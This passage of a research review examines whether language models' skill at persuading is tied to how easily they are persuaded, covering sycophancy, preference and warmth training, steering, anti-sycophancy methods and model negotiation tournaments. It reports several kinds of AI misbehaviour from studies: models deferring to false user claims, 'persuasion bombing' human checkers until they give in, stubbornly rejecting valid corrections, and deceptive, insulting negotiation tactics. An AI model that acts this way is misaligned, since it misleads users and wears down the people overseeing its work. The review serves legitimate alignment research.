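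Removing the explanations made Qwen much easier to persuade, even though its input still included its earlier answer. Qwen's own explanation may have made it harder to persuade, as Laustsen and colleagues suggest. But this test also removed Llama's explanation, which may have been weak enough to make Qwen less likely to change its answer. Removing one explanation at a time would separate these two possible causes.

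If a model's own explanations do protect it from persuasion, the same text could persuade other models and help the model that wrote it resist their arguments. That would make the model more persuasive and harder to persuade without making it any better at judging arguments. Two models on one task are too few to establish this. A useful next test would be to hide gpt-oss's earlier answers from it.

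Seeing an earlier answer had the opposite effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Suttle and Lillis's legal experiment. The format may explain the difference. Laustsen and colleagues showed the listener two opinions side by side, whereas the legal argument came as a reply to Claude's ruling and may have looked like a user's complaint.

### How rewarding approval could produce both

Preference training could make a model both more convincing and more deferential to users. The model writes several answers to a message, and a person or a reward model trained on people's choices picks the best one. Training then makes similar answers more likely.

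More training on raters' approval could raise persuasive skill and persuadability together. Suppose a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks for help with a speech about it. If raters slightly favor an answer that compliments the idea and writes the speech over one that corrects the mistake, thousands of such choices will teach the model to go along with users' claims. In other comparisons, neither answer contradicts the user, and raters choose the one that sounds clearer and more confident, which teaches the model to write convincingly.

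There is evidence that preference training makes models more deferential. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in *Science* in which people preferred sycophantic models, even when those models gave them bad advice. Early research on sycophancy and preference training found that models could become more helpful but less accurate as they learned to put users' satisfaction ahead of the truth. Yao and colleagues later found that tuned models gave way to users' objections more often than their base versions did.

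The *Science* study also found that sycophantic advice left participants more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise, so agreement can itself influence people. If persuasion includes strengthening a view that someone already holds, a model can persuade people by deferring to them, but this doesn't show that it could change their minds.

The evidence that preference training improves persuasive skill is weaker. OpenAI's newer post-training made GPT-4o more persuasive, but OpenAI has not published its methods. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) tested each training stage separately on an 8-billion-parameter Llama. They first trained it on conspiracy websites, because it otherwise refused to write persuasively. They then trained it on persuasive arguments, and finally on pairs of arguments for the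 same claim, one of which had changed readers' minds much more than the other.

In the experiment, 835 Americans read texts on ten political issues, such as whether to abolish the penny. Training on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations compared with conspiracy training alone, but a later stage of preference training added only 0.03. The preference pairs came from the same data as the earlier stage, so the model may have had little left to learn from them. The conspiracy-trained model was also a poor starting point, and some of the 0.30 gain may be recovery from that training. Even GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, so the experiment may have been a weak test of persuasive skill.

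This training also differed from ordinary preference training because it rewarded arguments that had changed people's minds, whereas a typical rater chooses the answer they like better. People may like an answer that agrees with them even if they learn nothing from it, so training for approval could increase deference more than it increases persuasive skill.

Training does not always leave a model deferential. MIT Sloan reports that researcher Steven Randazzo and colleagues use the term "persuasion bombing" for when a model defends its position with escalating rhetoric until the person checking its work gives in.

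### Training a model to be warm

Training a model to sound warmer changes its style more selectively. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote the chatbot replies in 3,667 message pairs from real conversations, making them warmer but keeping their content the same. They trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, on these replies and compared each with its original version on trivia, common falsehoods, disinformation and medical questions.

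The warm models gave about 7 percentage points more wrong answers on ordinary questions, and 11 points more when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Only about 4 of those 11 points therefore reflect greater deference to the user's belief, because the other 7 appeared even when the user stated no belief. The gap was about 12 points when users said they were sad.

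Even those 4 points could come from a smaller truth margin rather than greater sensitivity to the user's beliefs. Recording the probability of each answer, as De Marez and colleagues did, would show which explanation is right.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold style, error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Warmth, rather than retraining in general, therefore seems to cause the extra errors.

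These tests measured errors and agreement with users, so they don't show whether the warm models also became more persuasive. People may listen more willingly to a kind speaker. But the warm models' replies were about 16% shorter, which could make them less persuasive, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuade people largely by supplying a lot of information.

Results from model listeners suggest that empathy can persuade almost as well as information. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases when the persuader used information and 65.7% when it used empathy. However, their empathetic persuaders encouraged the listener to consider other perspectives, which is different from sounding warm. A simple test would be to have the warm and original versions of a model argue for the same claims in front of the same listeners. This would complete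 the comparison of the two versions as both persuaders and listeners.

### When people think they can't change an AI's mind

People's beliefs about AI can also affect how persuasive a model is. Tomaino and Jung had people discuss matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who argued against their view. They told some participants that the partner was an AI and others that it was a person, but a language model with the same instructions wrote all the replies.

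Participants who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. They used fewer negations and fewer words such as "but" and "however", and they gave fewer reasons for their own position. Tomaino explains that arguing back makes people harder to persuade because it leads them to think of more reasons for their view. In pilot studies, people rated AI as less persuadable than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it.

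Three further tests support this explanation. The AI's advantage shrank when the researchers told participants that the AI could be persuaded, and when they asked participants to try to persuade their partner. The advantage disappeared when participants read a message they couldn't answer.

The effect depends on how persuadable people think a model is, which may have little to do with how persuadable it really is. But the two could become linked if a sycophantic chatbot keeps giving in, because its users may come to see it as persuadable, argue with it more and be less influenced by it. Tomaino and Jung told people that the AI could be persuaded rather than letting them watch it give in, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

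Other studies disagree about how people respond when they know they are dealing with AI. Lu, Tormala and Duhachek found that people were more open to opposing political views when they thought the message came from an AI, according to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* Tormala attributes this to people seeing AI as well informed, unbiased and not trying to persuade them. *The Thin Line* instead found that people became more critical of arguments when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* reports that conversations with an AI reduced conspiracy beliefs whether or not people recognised it as AI. The effect may depend on the topic and on whether people can reply.

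### Looking for a shared feature inside a model

Researchers can look for a common cause inside a model by finding activity that accompanies sycophancy and then changing it. A model's internal activity at any point is a long list of numbers, h. A *linear probe* gives each number a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

P(sycophantic) = σ(w · h + b)

Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights define a direction in the model's activity. Researchers can *steer* the model by adding or subtracting some of that direction while it writes, and then check whether it becomes more or less sycophantic.

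*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses this method to locate sycophancy in particular parts of a model. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) finds features that strengthen steadily as answers become more sycophantic, and uses them to make Llama-3.1-8B less sycophantic. According to *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), earlier research found single directions that make a model agree more or less.

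These results concern the model as a listener, but the same method could test for a shared cause. An experimenter could find the direction for sycophancy, steer the model along it while it writes arguments, and show those arguments to a fixed set of listeners. If the arguments became more persuasive as the model became more sycophantic, the two abilities would share at least part of a mechanism. Steering can make writing less coherent, so the experimenter would also need to test arguments written while steering in a random direction. Single messages would work better than conversations, because a sycophantic persuader in a conversation might adopt the listener's view.

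A feature shared by persuading and being persuaded may be hard to find. *Room to Reconsider* used a probe and found only weak signs of a link between correcting wrong answers and abandoning right ones. Both are things a listener does, and persuading differs more from either than they do from each other.

### How opposite causes can cancel out

The table shows how each cause would be expected to affect the two abilities and which parts researchers have tested.

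| Cause | Persuasive skill | Persuadability | What has been tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of writing at length and trusting long text | Up | Up | Effect of length on one listener, but not whether the two habits go together |
| Better explanations | Up | Down, if the model sees its own | Both roles, in a few models on one task |
| Seeing its own earlier answer | No direct effect | Down or up, depending on the model | Listener only |
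| Rewarding approval | Up | Up | Each role in separate studies |
| Warmth training | Unclear | Up | Listener only |
| People's belief that AI can't be persuaded | Up | No direct effect | Persuader only |
| Greater knowledge | Up | Down on factual questions | Mostly each role in separate studies |

Rewarding approval is the most plausible cause of a positive correlation between persuasive skill and persuadability, and greater knowledge is the most plausible cause of a negative one. If models differ in both, the effects can cancel out. Here are four invented models, with each score measured from the average. Approval training raises both abilities by the same amount, while knowledge raises skill and lowers persuadability:

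| Model | Approval training | Knowledge | Persuasive skill | Persuadability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| B | +1 | −1 | 0 | +2 |
| C | −1 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The same two causes fully determine both skill and persuadability in these models, and giving any one model more approval training would make it both more persuasive and easier to persuade. But the correlation between skill and persuadability is exactly zero, so a study of these models would seem to support the view that persuading and resisting are separate traits.

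The correlation would also depend on which models a study included. Models A and B differ only in knowledge, so the more persuasive one is harder to persuade, whereas models A and C differ only in approval training, so the more persuasive one is easier to persuade. Studies of models from different generations may therefore find a different relationship from studies of equally capable models from different developers.

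## Can training change one without the other?

If further training changes how well a model persuades without changing how easily it is persuaded, or the reverse, then there is no fixed trade-off between the two.

Researchers describe two different trade-offs. Roy describes one between persuading and resisting persuasion, in which whatever makes a model persuasive also makes it easy to persuade. Others study one between resisting errors and accepting corrections, in which a model that learns to reject false claims starts rejecting true ones too. The second trade-off concerns only how a model responds to persuasion, so it could exist even if persuasive skill and persuadability were unrelated.

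### Training on what people like

Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, found 1.57 million pairs of tweets in which a company account had posted similar messages within 45 days but one had received more likes. They trained Vicuna-1.5, an open model with 13 billion parameters, on the accounts' tweets to predict a tweet's likes, write tweets that would get a given number of likes, and turn the less popular tweet of a pair into a more popular one.

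The table shows how often each model picked the more popular tweet of a pair, where guessing would give 50%, and how another model rated its rewritten tweets:

| Model | Correct picks | Rating of rewritten tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5 13B, before training | 50.1% | 877 |
| Llama-3-70B | 54.3% | 1187 |
| GPT-4 | 56.2% | 1213 |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 1251 |
| Vicuna-1.5 13B, after training | 80.9% | 1293 |

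The ratings work like chess ratings. A lead of d points gives an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the trained model's 42-point lead means its tweets would beat GPT-4o's about 56% of the time. That is a small advantage, but GPT-4o is probably a much larger model.

In the 2025 conference version, Singh and colleagues say that models are barely better than random at predicting what persuades but much better at writing persuasively. GPT-4o picked the more popular of two tweets only 62% of the time, but its rewritten tweets would beat the less popular originals about 83% of the time. The gap suggests that a model can write appealing text without being good at judging what will appeal, though improving a weak tweet may just be easier than choosing between two similar ones.

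The ratings came from a 13-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned from the same collection of tweets, including the test ones, so it may have favored the trained model's style. Likes also don't show that anyone changed their mind. Singh and colleagues did not test whether their training made the model easier or harder to persuade.

### Training on successful arguments

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* used a more direct signal, rewarding Llama-3.2-3B when it moved an 8-billion-parameter Llama listener towards its position. After training, its average persuasion gains were comparable to those of some larger models but still below those of the leading ones. It also became more persuasive with Mistral and Qwen listeners, so it had learned more than the weaknesses of one listener.

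Ju and colleagues trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to choose better tactics. Each model argued for false versions of up to 3,000 facts, using tactics such as flattery, appeals to authority and fluent writing. The researchers then used preference training to favor arguments that had worked over failed arguments for the same claim.

The gains were small and uneven. With no tactic specified, the success rate rose from 29.0% to 30.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 68.1% to 69.6% for Falcon-3-7B, but fell from 44.4% to 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gain came when Llama had to use flattery, which succeeded 20.8% of the time before training and 33.5% after.

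Even these gains are hard to interpret, because the models argued with copies of themselves. If the trained version also played the listener, a higher success rate could mean that it had become easier to persuade. Ju and colleagues checked that the models had kept their general knowledge after training but did not retest their resistance to persuasion. The experiments that used further training to improve political persuasion did not test the models as listeners either.

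### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

Training a model to resist persuasion usually requires examples with known right answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) avoids this requirement by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule for surveys that rewards answers that are more common than the respondents predicted. In place of survey respondents, it uses 64 replies from the same model.

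For each true/false question, the model also saw a user's opinion. Every reply gave an answer and predicted what percentage of people would answer "true". An answer's score was

ln(actual share / predicted share)

where the actual share is the proportion of the 64 replies that gave the answer, and the predicted share is the geometric mean of their predictions. A second score rewarded replies whose predictions were close to the actual split. Training then made replies with above-average total scores more likely.

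Suppose the user wrongly says that a statement is true, but 70% of the replies call it false. If every reply predicted that 60% of replies would say "false", then "false" scores ln(0.7/0.6), or 0.15, and "true" scores ln(0.3/0.4), or −0.29. The replies' second scores are equal because they all made the same prediction, so training favors "false".

The method assumes that an honest reply reflects the model's own belief, while a sycophantic one repeats the user's view. Mytsyk and colleagues proved that, under this and other assumptions, honest replies earn more reward on average in a large enough group. However, this depends on good predictions. If every reply in the example had predicted 80% for "false", "true" would score 0.41 and training would favor agreeing with the user. In four of five runs that used this kind of reward, sycophancy rose at first and then fell.

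The method worked well on SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user gave an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%. But of the four other small models tested, only Phi-3-mini became significantly less sycophantic on these questions, and only with one of two prompts. In five-turn conversations, all five models held their positions longer after training, and the increase was significant for three of them.

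Fine-tuning on synthetic examples with known answers lowered SmolLM3's rate further, to 1%, using about one-eightieth of the computation. The truth serum is therefore mainly useful when correct answers are scarce.

A low rate of changed answers can also be misleading. When Mytsyk and colleagues removed the reward for accurate predictions, SmolLM3 began giving the same answer to every question. It looked resistant under the prompt used in training, although its accuracy had fallen to about 50%. They noticed the problem because they also measured accuracy, but they did not test whether their trained models still accepted good corrections or how persuasive the models were.

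Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, trained models on cases in which the models had given in to misinformation. Afterwards, GPT-4o-mini resisted 98.6% of the time, and Mistral 7B's rate rose from 35.7% to 79.3%. The Llama models stayed below 14%, so the effect of this kind of training can vary widely between models. All the test messages were misleading, so some of the apparent resistance may be a tendency to reject accurate messages too.

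### Protecting an agent without retraining it

Robinson and colleagues made agents more resistant to bad advice without training them. They built a *vigilance harness*, a program that puts three separate questions to the model. For the first, the model identifies the action an adviser recommends. For the second, it rates that action from −1 to 1 without seeing the adviser's argument. For the third, it says what it would do without advice.

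The harness keeps a trust score between 0 and 1 for the adviser and raises or lowers it based on the ratings. When the adviser and the model disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if this score is higher than the model's estimated success rate without advice.

The harness raised success under malicious advice by 36.4 percentage points and lowered success under good advice by 17.2. This cancelled most of the effect of both kinds of advice, leaving agents within about 4 points of their unadvised performance. A simple warning that the advice might be manipulative raised success under malicious advice only half as much as the harness did, but lowered success under good advice by a similar amount.

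The way the harness updates its trust score explains much of this. Suppose trust starts at 0.5 and the model succeeds 70% of the time without advice. One recommendation rated 0.54, the average for good advice, raises trust to only about 0.57, so the harness ignores the advice. The shopping and coding tasks required only one decision, so the adviser had little chance to earn more trust. The harness protected agents mostly by making them act as if they had no adviser.

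The harness doesn't change the model's parameters, so the model can write arguments exactly as before. A developer can therefore make an agent harder to mislead without making the underlying model less persuasive. This doesn't show whether training can do the same.

### Why training only to resist makes a model stubborn

In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) introduced a way to train models both to resist persuasion and to accept it. They had Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B discuss trivia questions. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, some to persuade its partner and others to accept or resist the partner's view. Each reply led to further replies, forming a tree of possible conversations.

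Stengel-Eskin and colleagues gave each reply in a conversation one point if its answer was right, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. In one conversation, a model insisted that the answer was Shirley Bassey after its partner suggested Paul McCartney. Its reply scored well because it was right and led to two more right answers. The team then paired replies that gave different answers at the same point in a conversation, and trained models to prefer the higher-scoring reply in each pair.

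In some pairs, the better reply kept a right answer, and in others it accepted a correction. The balanced training used equal numbers of both. A second version used only the pairs that rewarded resistance. The table shows how often three models ended with the right answer when their partner argued for a wrong answer or for the right one:

| Model | Training | Kept a right answer | Accepted a correction |
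|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| | Resist only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| | Balanced | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| | Resist only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| | Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5% | 61.5% |
| | Resist only | 50.7% | 13.7% |
| | Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% |

Training only to resist made all three models much worse at accepting corrections. In every training pair, the better reply rejected the partner's answer, so a model could do well by always disagreeing. In some runs, the 70-billion-parameter Llama stopped answering questions, which explains why it didn't even get better at keeping right answers.

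*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a training signal with a similar risk. When a user says they favor a wrong option, the model learns to give the answer it would have given without that remark. A model that learned this too broadly would also ignore users who suggested the right option.

Balanced training made both Llama models better at keeping right answers and at accepting corrections, so improving one does not have to worsen the other. Mistral, however, accepted somewhat fewer corrections than before.

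Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined how the 8-billion-parameter Llama, after balanced training, decided when to switch answers. They could predict its choice about 96% of the time from the probabilities the model gave to its own answer and to its partner's. How confident each side sounded made no significant difference. The model seems to have learned to adopt whichever answer was more plausible to it. This rule is sensible when the model has some relevant knowledge, but it can't help much when the model rates the true answer as unlikely.

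### Where balance is harder to achieve

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, compared the same two kinds of training on Llama-3.1-8B. They put the model through three rounds of persuasion on each question, using difficult knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and questions about safety. The last column, calculated from their figures, shows how accurate the model would be if someone challenged every answer, arguing for the right answer when the model was wrong and for a wrong one when it was right.

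| Questions | Training | Errors corrected | Right answers abandoned | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | None | 98.7% | 96.7% | 63% |
| | Resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 43% |
| | Balanced | 89.4% | 73.5% | 66% |
| Safety | None | 71.7% | 94.2% | 24% |
| | Resist only | 1.2% | 0.7% | 90% |
| | Balanced | 70.3% | 14.0% | 84% |

On safety questions, the model abandoned far fewer right answers after balanced training and still accepted nearly as many corrections. On knowledge questions, it still abandoned nearly three-quarters of its right answers. Good and bad messages both began by announcing "the correct answer", so the model had to judge their claims to tell them apart. It often lacked the knowledge to do this on the knowledge questions, only 37% of which it had initially answered correctly.

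Refusing corrections hurt the model least where it was usually right. After resist-only training, it answered 90% of the safety questions correctly before any persuasion, so refusing nearly every correction did little harm. On knowledge questions, refusing corrections made it do worse than the untrained model, which accepted almost everything.

Ma and colleagues also found that training a model both to resist unsupported pressure and to accept evidence only sometimes works. They trained four small models to do one, the other, or both. When Llama-3.1-8B learned only to resist, it abandoned right answers on a fact-checking task 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected errors about 50 points less often when shown evidence. But on questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training improved both resistance and correction.

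Training on both goals improved both sides in 9 of 16 combinations of model and task. Qwen3-8B benefited least, improving on both sides in only one of four tasks. It was already much better than the other models at resisting pressure, so it had less to gain.

Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components contribute to yielding under pressure and to accepting evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found further evidence for this in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* when they removed a tiny set of parameters that supported sycophancy in open models. The models became less sycophantic but also less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

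Newer models showed the same connection. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a trustworthy source made the suggestion, the rate was only 27% for Opus 5 but 98% for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct. Opus 5 would look much better than Sonnet 5 on a test of sycophancy alone, but part of its advantage seems to be a general reluctance to change its answers.

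The balanced training of the Llama models shows that a model can learn to use components selectively even when two behaviors share them. Teaching a model to reason about a suggestion may help it do this. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) tested how often models that had got a question wrong accepted the right answer when a user tentatively offered it. Models trained to reason through the question accepted it 64.8% to 79.6% of the time, compared with 27.4% to 46.7% for models fine-tuned on ordinary anti-sycophancy examples.

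*Room to Reconsider* reports that the balance between correcting errors and abandoning right answers also depends on how long a model's replies may be during testing. Tests that allow only a letter or a single word leave little room to reason, so they may exaggerate the conflict between resisting errors and accepting corrections.

### Persuading and resisting have not had the same test

The evidence supports an avoidable trade-off between resisting errors and accepting corrections. There is no comparable evidence of a trade-off between persuading and resisting persuasion, because the studies trained models either as persuaders or as listeners and did not measure how this changed their performance in the other role.

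The closest thing to a joint test comes from Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, who had a 70-billion-parameter Llama answer trivia questions with an 8-billion-parameter partner. Each model had to persuade the other and decide when to yield. Before training, the weaker model often made the stronger one do worse when the stronger one spoke first. Changing which model spoke first shifted accuracy by 82% of the gap between the two models' accuracies when they worked alone. After balanced training of the larger model, this fell to 18%, and the pair's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

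The larger model may have become more persuasive, since its training rewarded replies that led either model to right answers later in the conversation. But it may only have become better at sticking to right answers, which would also give its partner more time to accept them. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by having the original and trained versions argue for the same answers to the same listeners.

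Before training, Ju and colleagues tested every model as both persuader and listener against all the others. They could have repeated this test with one trained model at a time, leaving its opponents unchanged, to see whether learning to persuade also changed how easily that model was persuaded.

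## Models as negotiators

A negotiator has to win concessions from the other side and limit its own, so it needs to persuade and resist persuasion in the same conversation. Bargaining over a price tests both abilities, but a good price can come from arguing well, refusing to yield, or both, and most studies don't separate the two.

A buyer's *reservation price* is the most it will pay, and a seller's is the least it will accept. If the buyer's is higher, the difference is the *bargaining surplus*, which the final price divides between them. If the buyer's reservation price is b, the seller's is s and the final price is p, the buyer's share of the surplus is (b − p) / (b − s) and the seller gets the rest. If the seller's reservation price is higher than the buyer's, no price suits both, so at least one of them should refuse the deal.

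### Why a better persuader can get a worse price

Here is an invented example. An item costs the seller 60 and is worth 100 to the buyer, and the talks start at a price of 80. Each side shifts the price in its favour by 20 times its own persuasive skill times the other side's persuadability. The seller scores 0.8 on both. The buyer has a skill of 0.5 and a persuadability of 0.3. The final price is:

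80 + (20 × 0.8 × 0.3) − (20 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 80 + 4.8 − 8 = 76.8

The seller is the better persuader but gets only 16.8 of the surplus of 40, or 42%. Raising its skill to the maximum of 1 would increase the price only to 78, while halving its persuadability would increase it to 80.8.

The price alone doesn't show which side persuades better. Suppose we subtract each side's persuadability from its skill, so that the seller's skill is 0 and the buyer's is 0.2. The price is still 80 + 0 − 3.2 = 76.8, although the seller has become the worse persuader. If every model in a tournament followed this formula, the same subtraction would leave every price unchanged, because it weakens both sides' pushes equally. Even a full table of prices would then fit quite different relationships between skill and persuadability. Real bargaining is less regular, but the same problem arises whenever a study records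 only the final price.

### Early tests gave no clear ranking

In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) had four models haggle over an object that cost the seller 40 and was worth 60 to the buyer. GPT-4 was the best buyer, paying about 41 on average, but all the models got similar prices as sellers.

*Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 followed instructions best but often got worse deals than GPT-3.5. When the two sides had opposing interests on a single issue, GPT-4 took 46% of the payoff in the deals it reached, and GPT-3.5 took 61%. Each agent also privately noted which offers it would accept. Both models' offers matched these notes about 90% of the time, so the gap doesn't come from one model keeping to its own limits more consistently.

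A model can also do well in one role and badly in the other. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-3.5 gained less than 1 unit as a seller in English but more than 26 as a buyer, while GPT-4o gained about 20 as a seller. GPT-3.5's poor selling may come partly from misinterpreting the task. Bianchi and colleagues found that in 20% of its buying and selling games, it seemed to aim to sell at exactly what the object had cost.

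### Stronger models now usually get better prices

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations among five models. Every model bought from and sold to every other model and a copy of itself, over the same 600 products. The agents made binding offers through commands separate from their messages, so the terms of each deal were clear. For 200 of the products, the seller's cost was above the buyer's limit, so any deal broke at least one side's limit.

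| Model | Share of surplus as buyer | Share of surplus as seller | Sold below cost when no good deal existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 72.6% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 49.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 57.7% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 57.6% | 1.9% |

Sellers did better overall, probably because they named the first price. The two strongest models led in both roles, but the other three ranked in a different order as buyers than as sellers. The seller's share also depended on the buyer, since o3 took 88.4% of the surplus when selling to Gemini 2.5 Flash and 67.7% when selling to itself.

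Newer models also differ in how well they bargain. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulated supply-chain bargaining, Gemini 3 Pro took 54% of the surplus when buying from GPT-5.2 and 57% when selling to it, but split the surplus almost evenly with a copy of itself. A company that tested its agent only against copies of that agent would miss this kind of advantage.

The best evidence on parameter count comes from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested six Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. Larger models got better prices in both roles, whether they bargained with one another or with DeepSeek-R1. This fits the argument from capability, but the prices don't show how much of the improvement came from persuading and how much from resisting persuasion.

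Size and generation are less reliable guides to bargaining success across developers. In *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 13 models bargained with the same simulated opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 took the largest share of the surplus, 69%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 took 66%. Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, took 64%, and GPT-5.5 took 61%. GPT-4o-mini took 19%, about half as much as a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with each offer.

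Zhu and colleagues also found that the choice of seller mattered more than the choice of buyer. The average discount varied by 14.9 points across sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer, but by only 2.6 points across buyers when GPT-3.5 was the seller. These talks started from a public retail price, so a seller did well mainly by refusing discounts. The result therefore resembles the earlier finding that models differ more as listeners than as persuaders. But GPT-3.5 may have been such a weak seller that any buyer could get a large discount from it. Bianchi and colleagues, by contrast, found larger differences between buyers than between sellers.

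### Good bargainers can still break their limits

The no-deal cases in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament provide separate evidence on persuasion and resistance. As the buyer, o3 got GPT-4.1 to sell below cost in 11.5% of these cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 9.5%. o3 broke its own limit in only 0.1%. On these measures, o3 was the most persuasive model and one of the hardest to push past its limit.

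GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash sold below cost almost only to o3. GPT-4.1 did so at a rate of 11.5% against o3, which is enough to produce its 2.3% average across the five buyers. Without o3, both models' rates would have been close to zero.

A model that gets poor prices may still respect its limits. DeepSeek-V3 took the smallest share of the surplus as a seller but sold below cost less often than GPT-4.1. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro compromised quickly but kept to its limit when no good deal was possible. GLM-5.1 bargained hard and got better prices but sometimes made offers beyond its limit, though none of them led to a deal.

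Breaches were more common in Zhu and colleagues' simulated shops. The researchers set some budgets too low for any sensible deal, to see whether buyers would walk away.

| Model | Bought over budget | Sold below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

The weakest models broke their limits most often, but o3, the strongest bargainer, went over budget more often than GPT-4o-mini. In the other tournament, o3 almost always stayed within its limit, but the prompt there made agents check each offer against their limit, and they had to accept through a command. In the simulated shops, GPT-4o judged from the conversation whether the two sides had a deal, so it may have misread some messages.

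Some buyers lost money without going over budget. Sellers often asked early how much the buyer could spend. Many buyers revealed their budget, although they were told to do so only if necessary, and sellers then raised their offers towards that figure. Some buyers paid more than the retail price. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, and their average discount was almost 9 points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets.

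### What first offers do

In both recent tournaments between models, the strongest bargainer opened aggressively. In one, Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82% to 92% of the surplus in its first offer. In the other, o3 opened at 3.04 times its cost on average as a seller, while the other models opened at about twice theirs.

But o3 also made the largest concessions of any seller, giving up 55% of its remaining margin per round. On an item that cost 100, it would open at about 304 and still be asking 192 after one such concession, which is close to where the other sellers started. A low concession rate is therefore a poor measure of resistance to persuasion, because a seller that opens higher can afford to concede more.

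These comparisons don't prove that the high first offers caused the good results, since o3 may also have bargained better in other ways. Bianchi and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the first and final prices when GPT-4 played both sides. But they varied the seller's cost between games, and a seller with higher costs has reason both to ask for more and to hold out for more.

GPT-4 also tended to propose the midpoint between the last two offers, which rewards an opponent for starting with an extreme offer. It did even worse in some games where the object was worth about ten times more to the buyer than it had cost the seller, responding to the first offer with a higher price in 41% of them.

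People may bargain harder than models do. In an experiment from *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026), models made cautious offers that the other side usually accepted. People conceded less in their offers and were refused more often, and the two groups had similar total gains.

### Warmth closes deals and dominance improves their terms

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. The agents then carried out about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a tenancy and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions rather than the model.

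Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals. In negotiations over several issues, they also earned more points overall but fewer per deal. Agents with more dominant instructions earned more points per deal.

Warm agents may have earned less per deal because they conceded more. They may also have closed difficult, low-value deals that other agents would have failed to close, which would lower their average even if they conceded no more than other agents in easier negotiations. Comparing results for the same scenario and opponent, with and without the warm instructions, would help show which explanation is right.

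Emotional tactics can work, but they risk ending a negotiation without a deal. Bianchi and colleagues found that GPT-4 gained 20% more against an ordinary copy of itself when it pretended to be desperate. In a game about dividing $100, a GPT-4 that schemed and insulted its opponent got the larger share in 82% of the games that had a winner. But its average payoff was no better than an ordinary GPT-4's, because more of its games ended without a deal.

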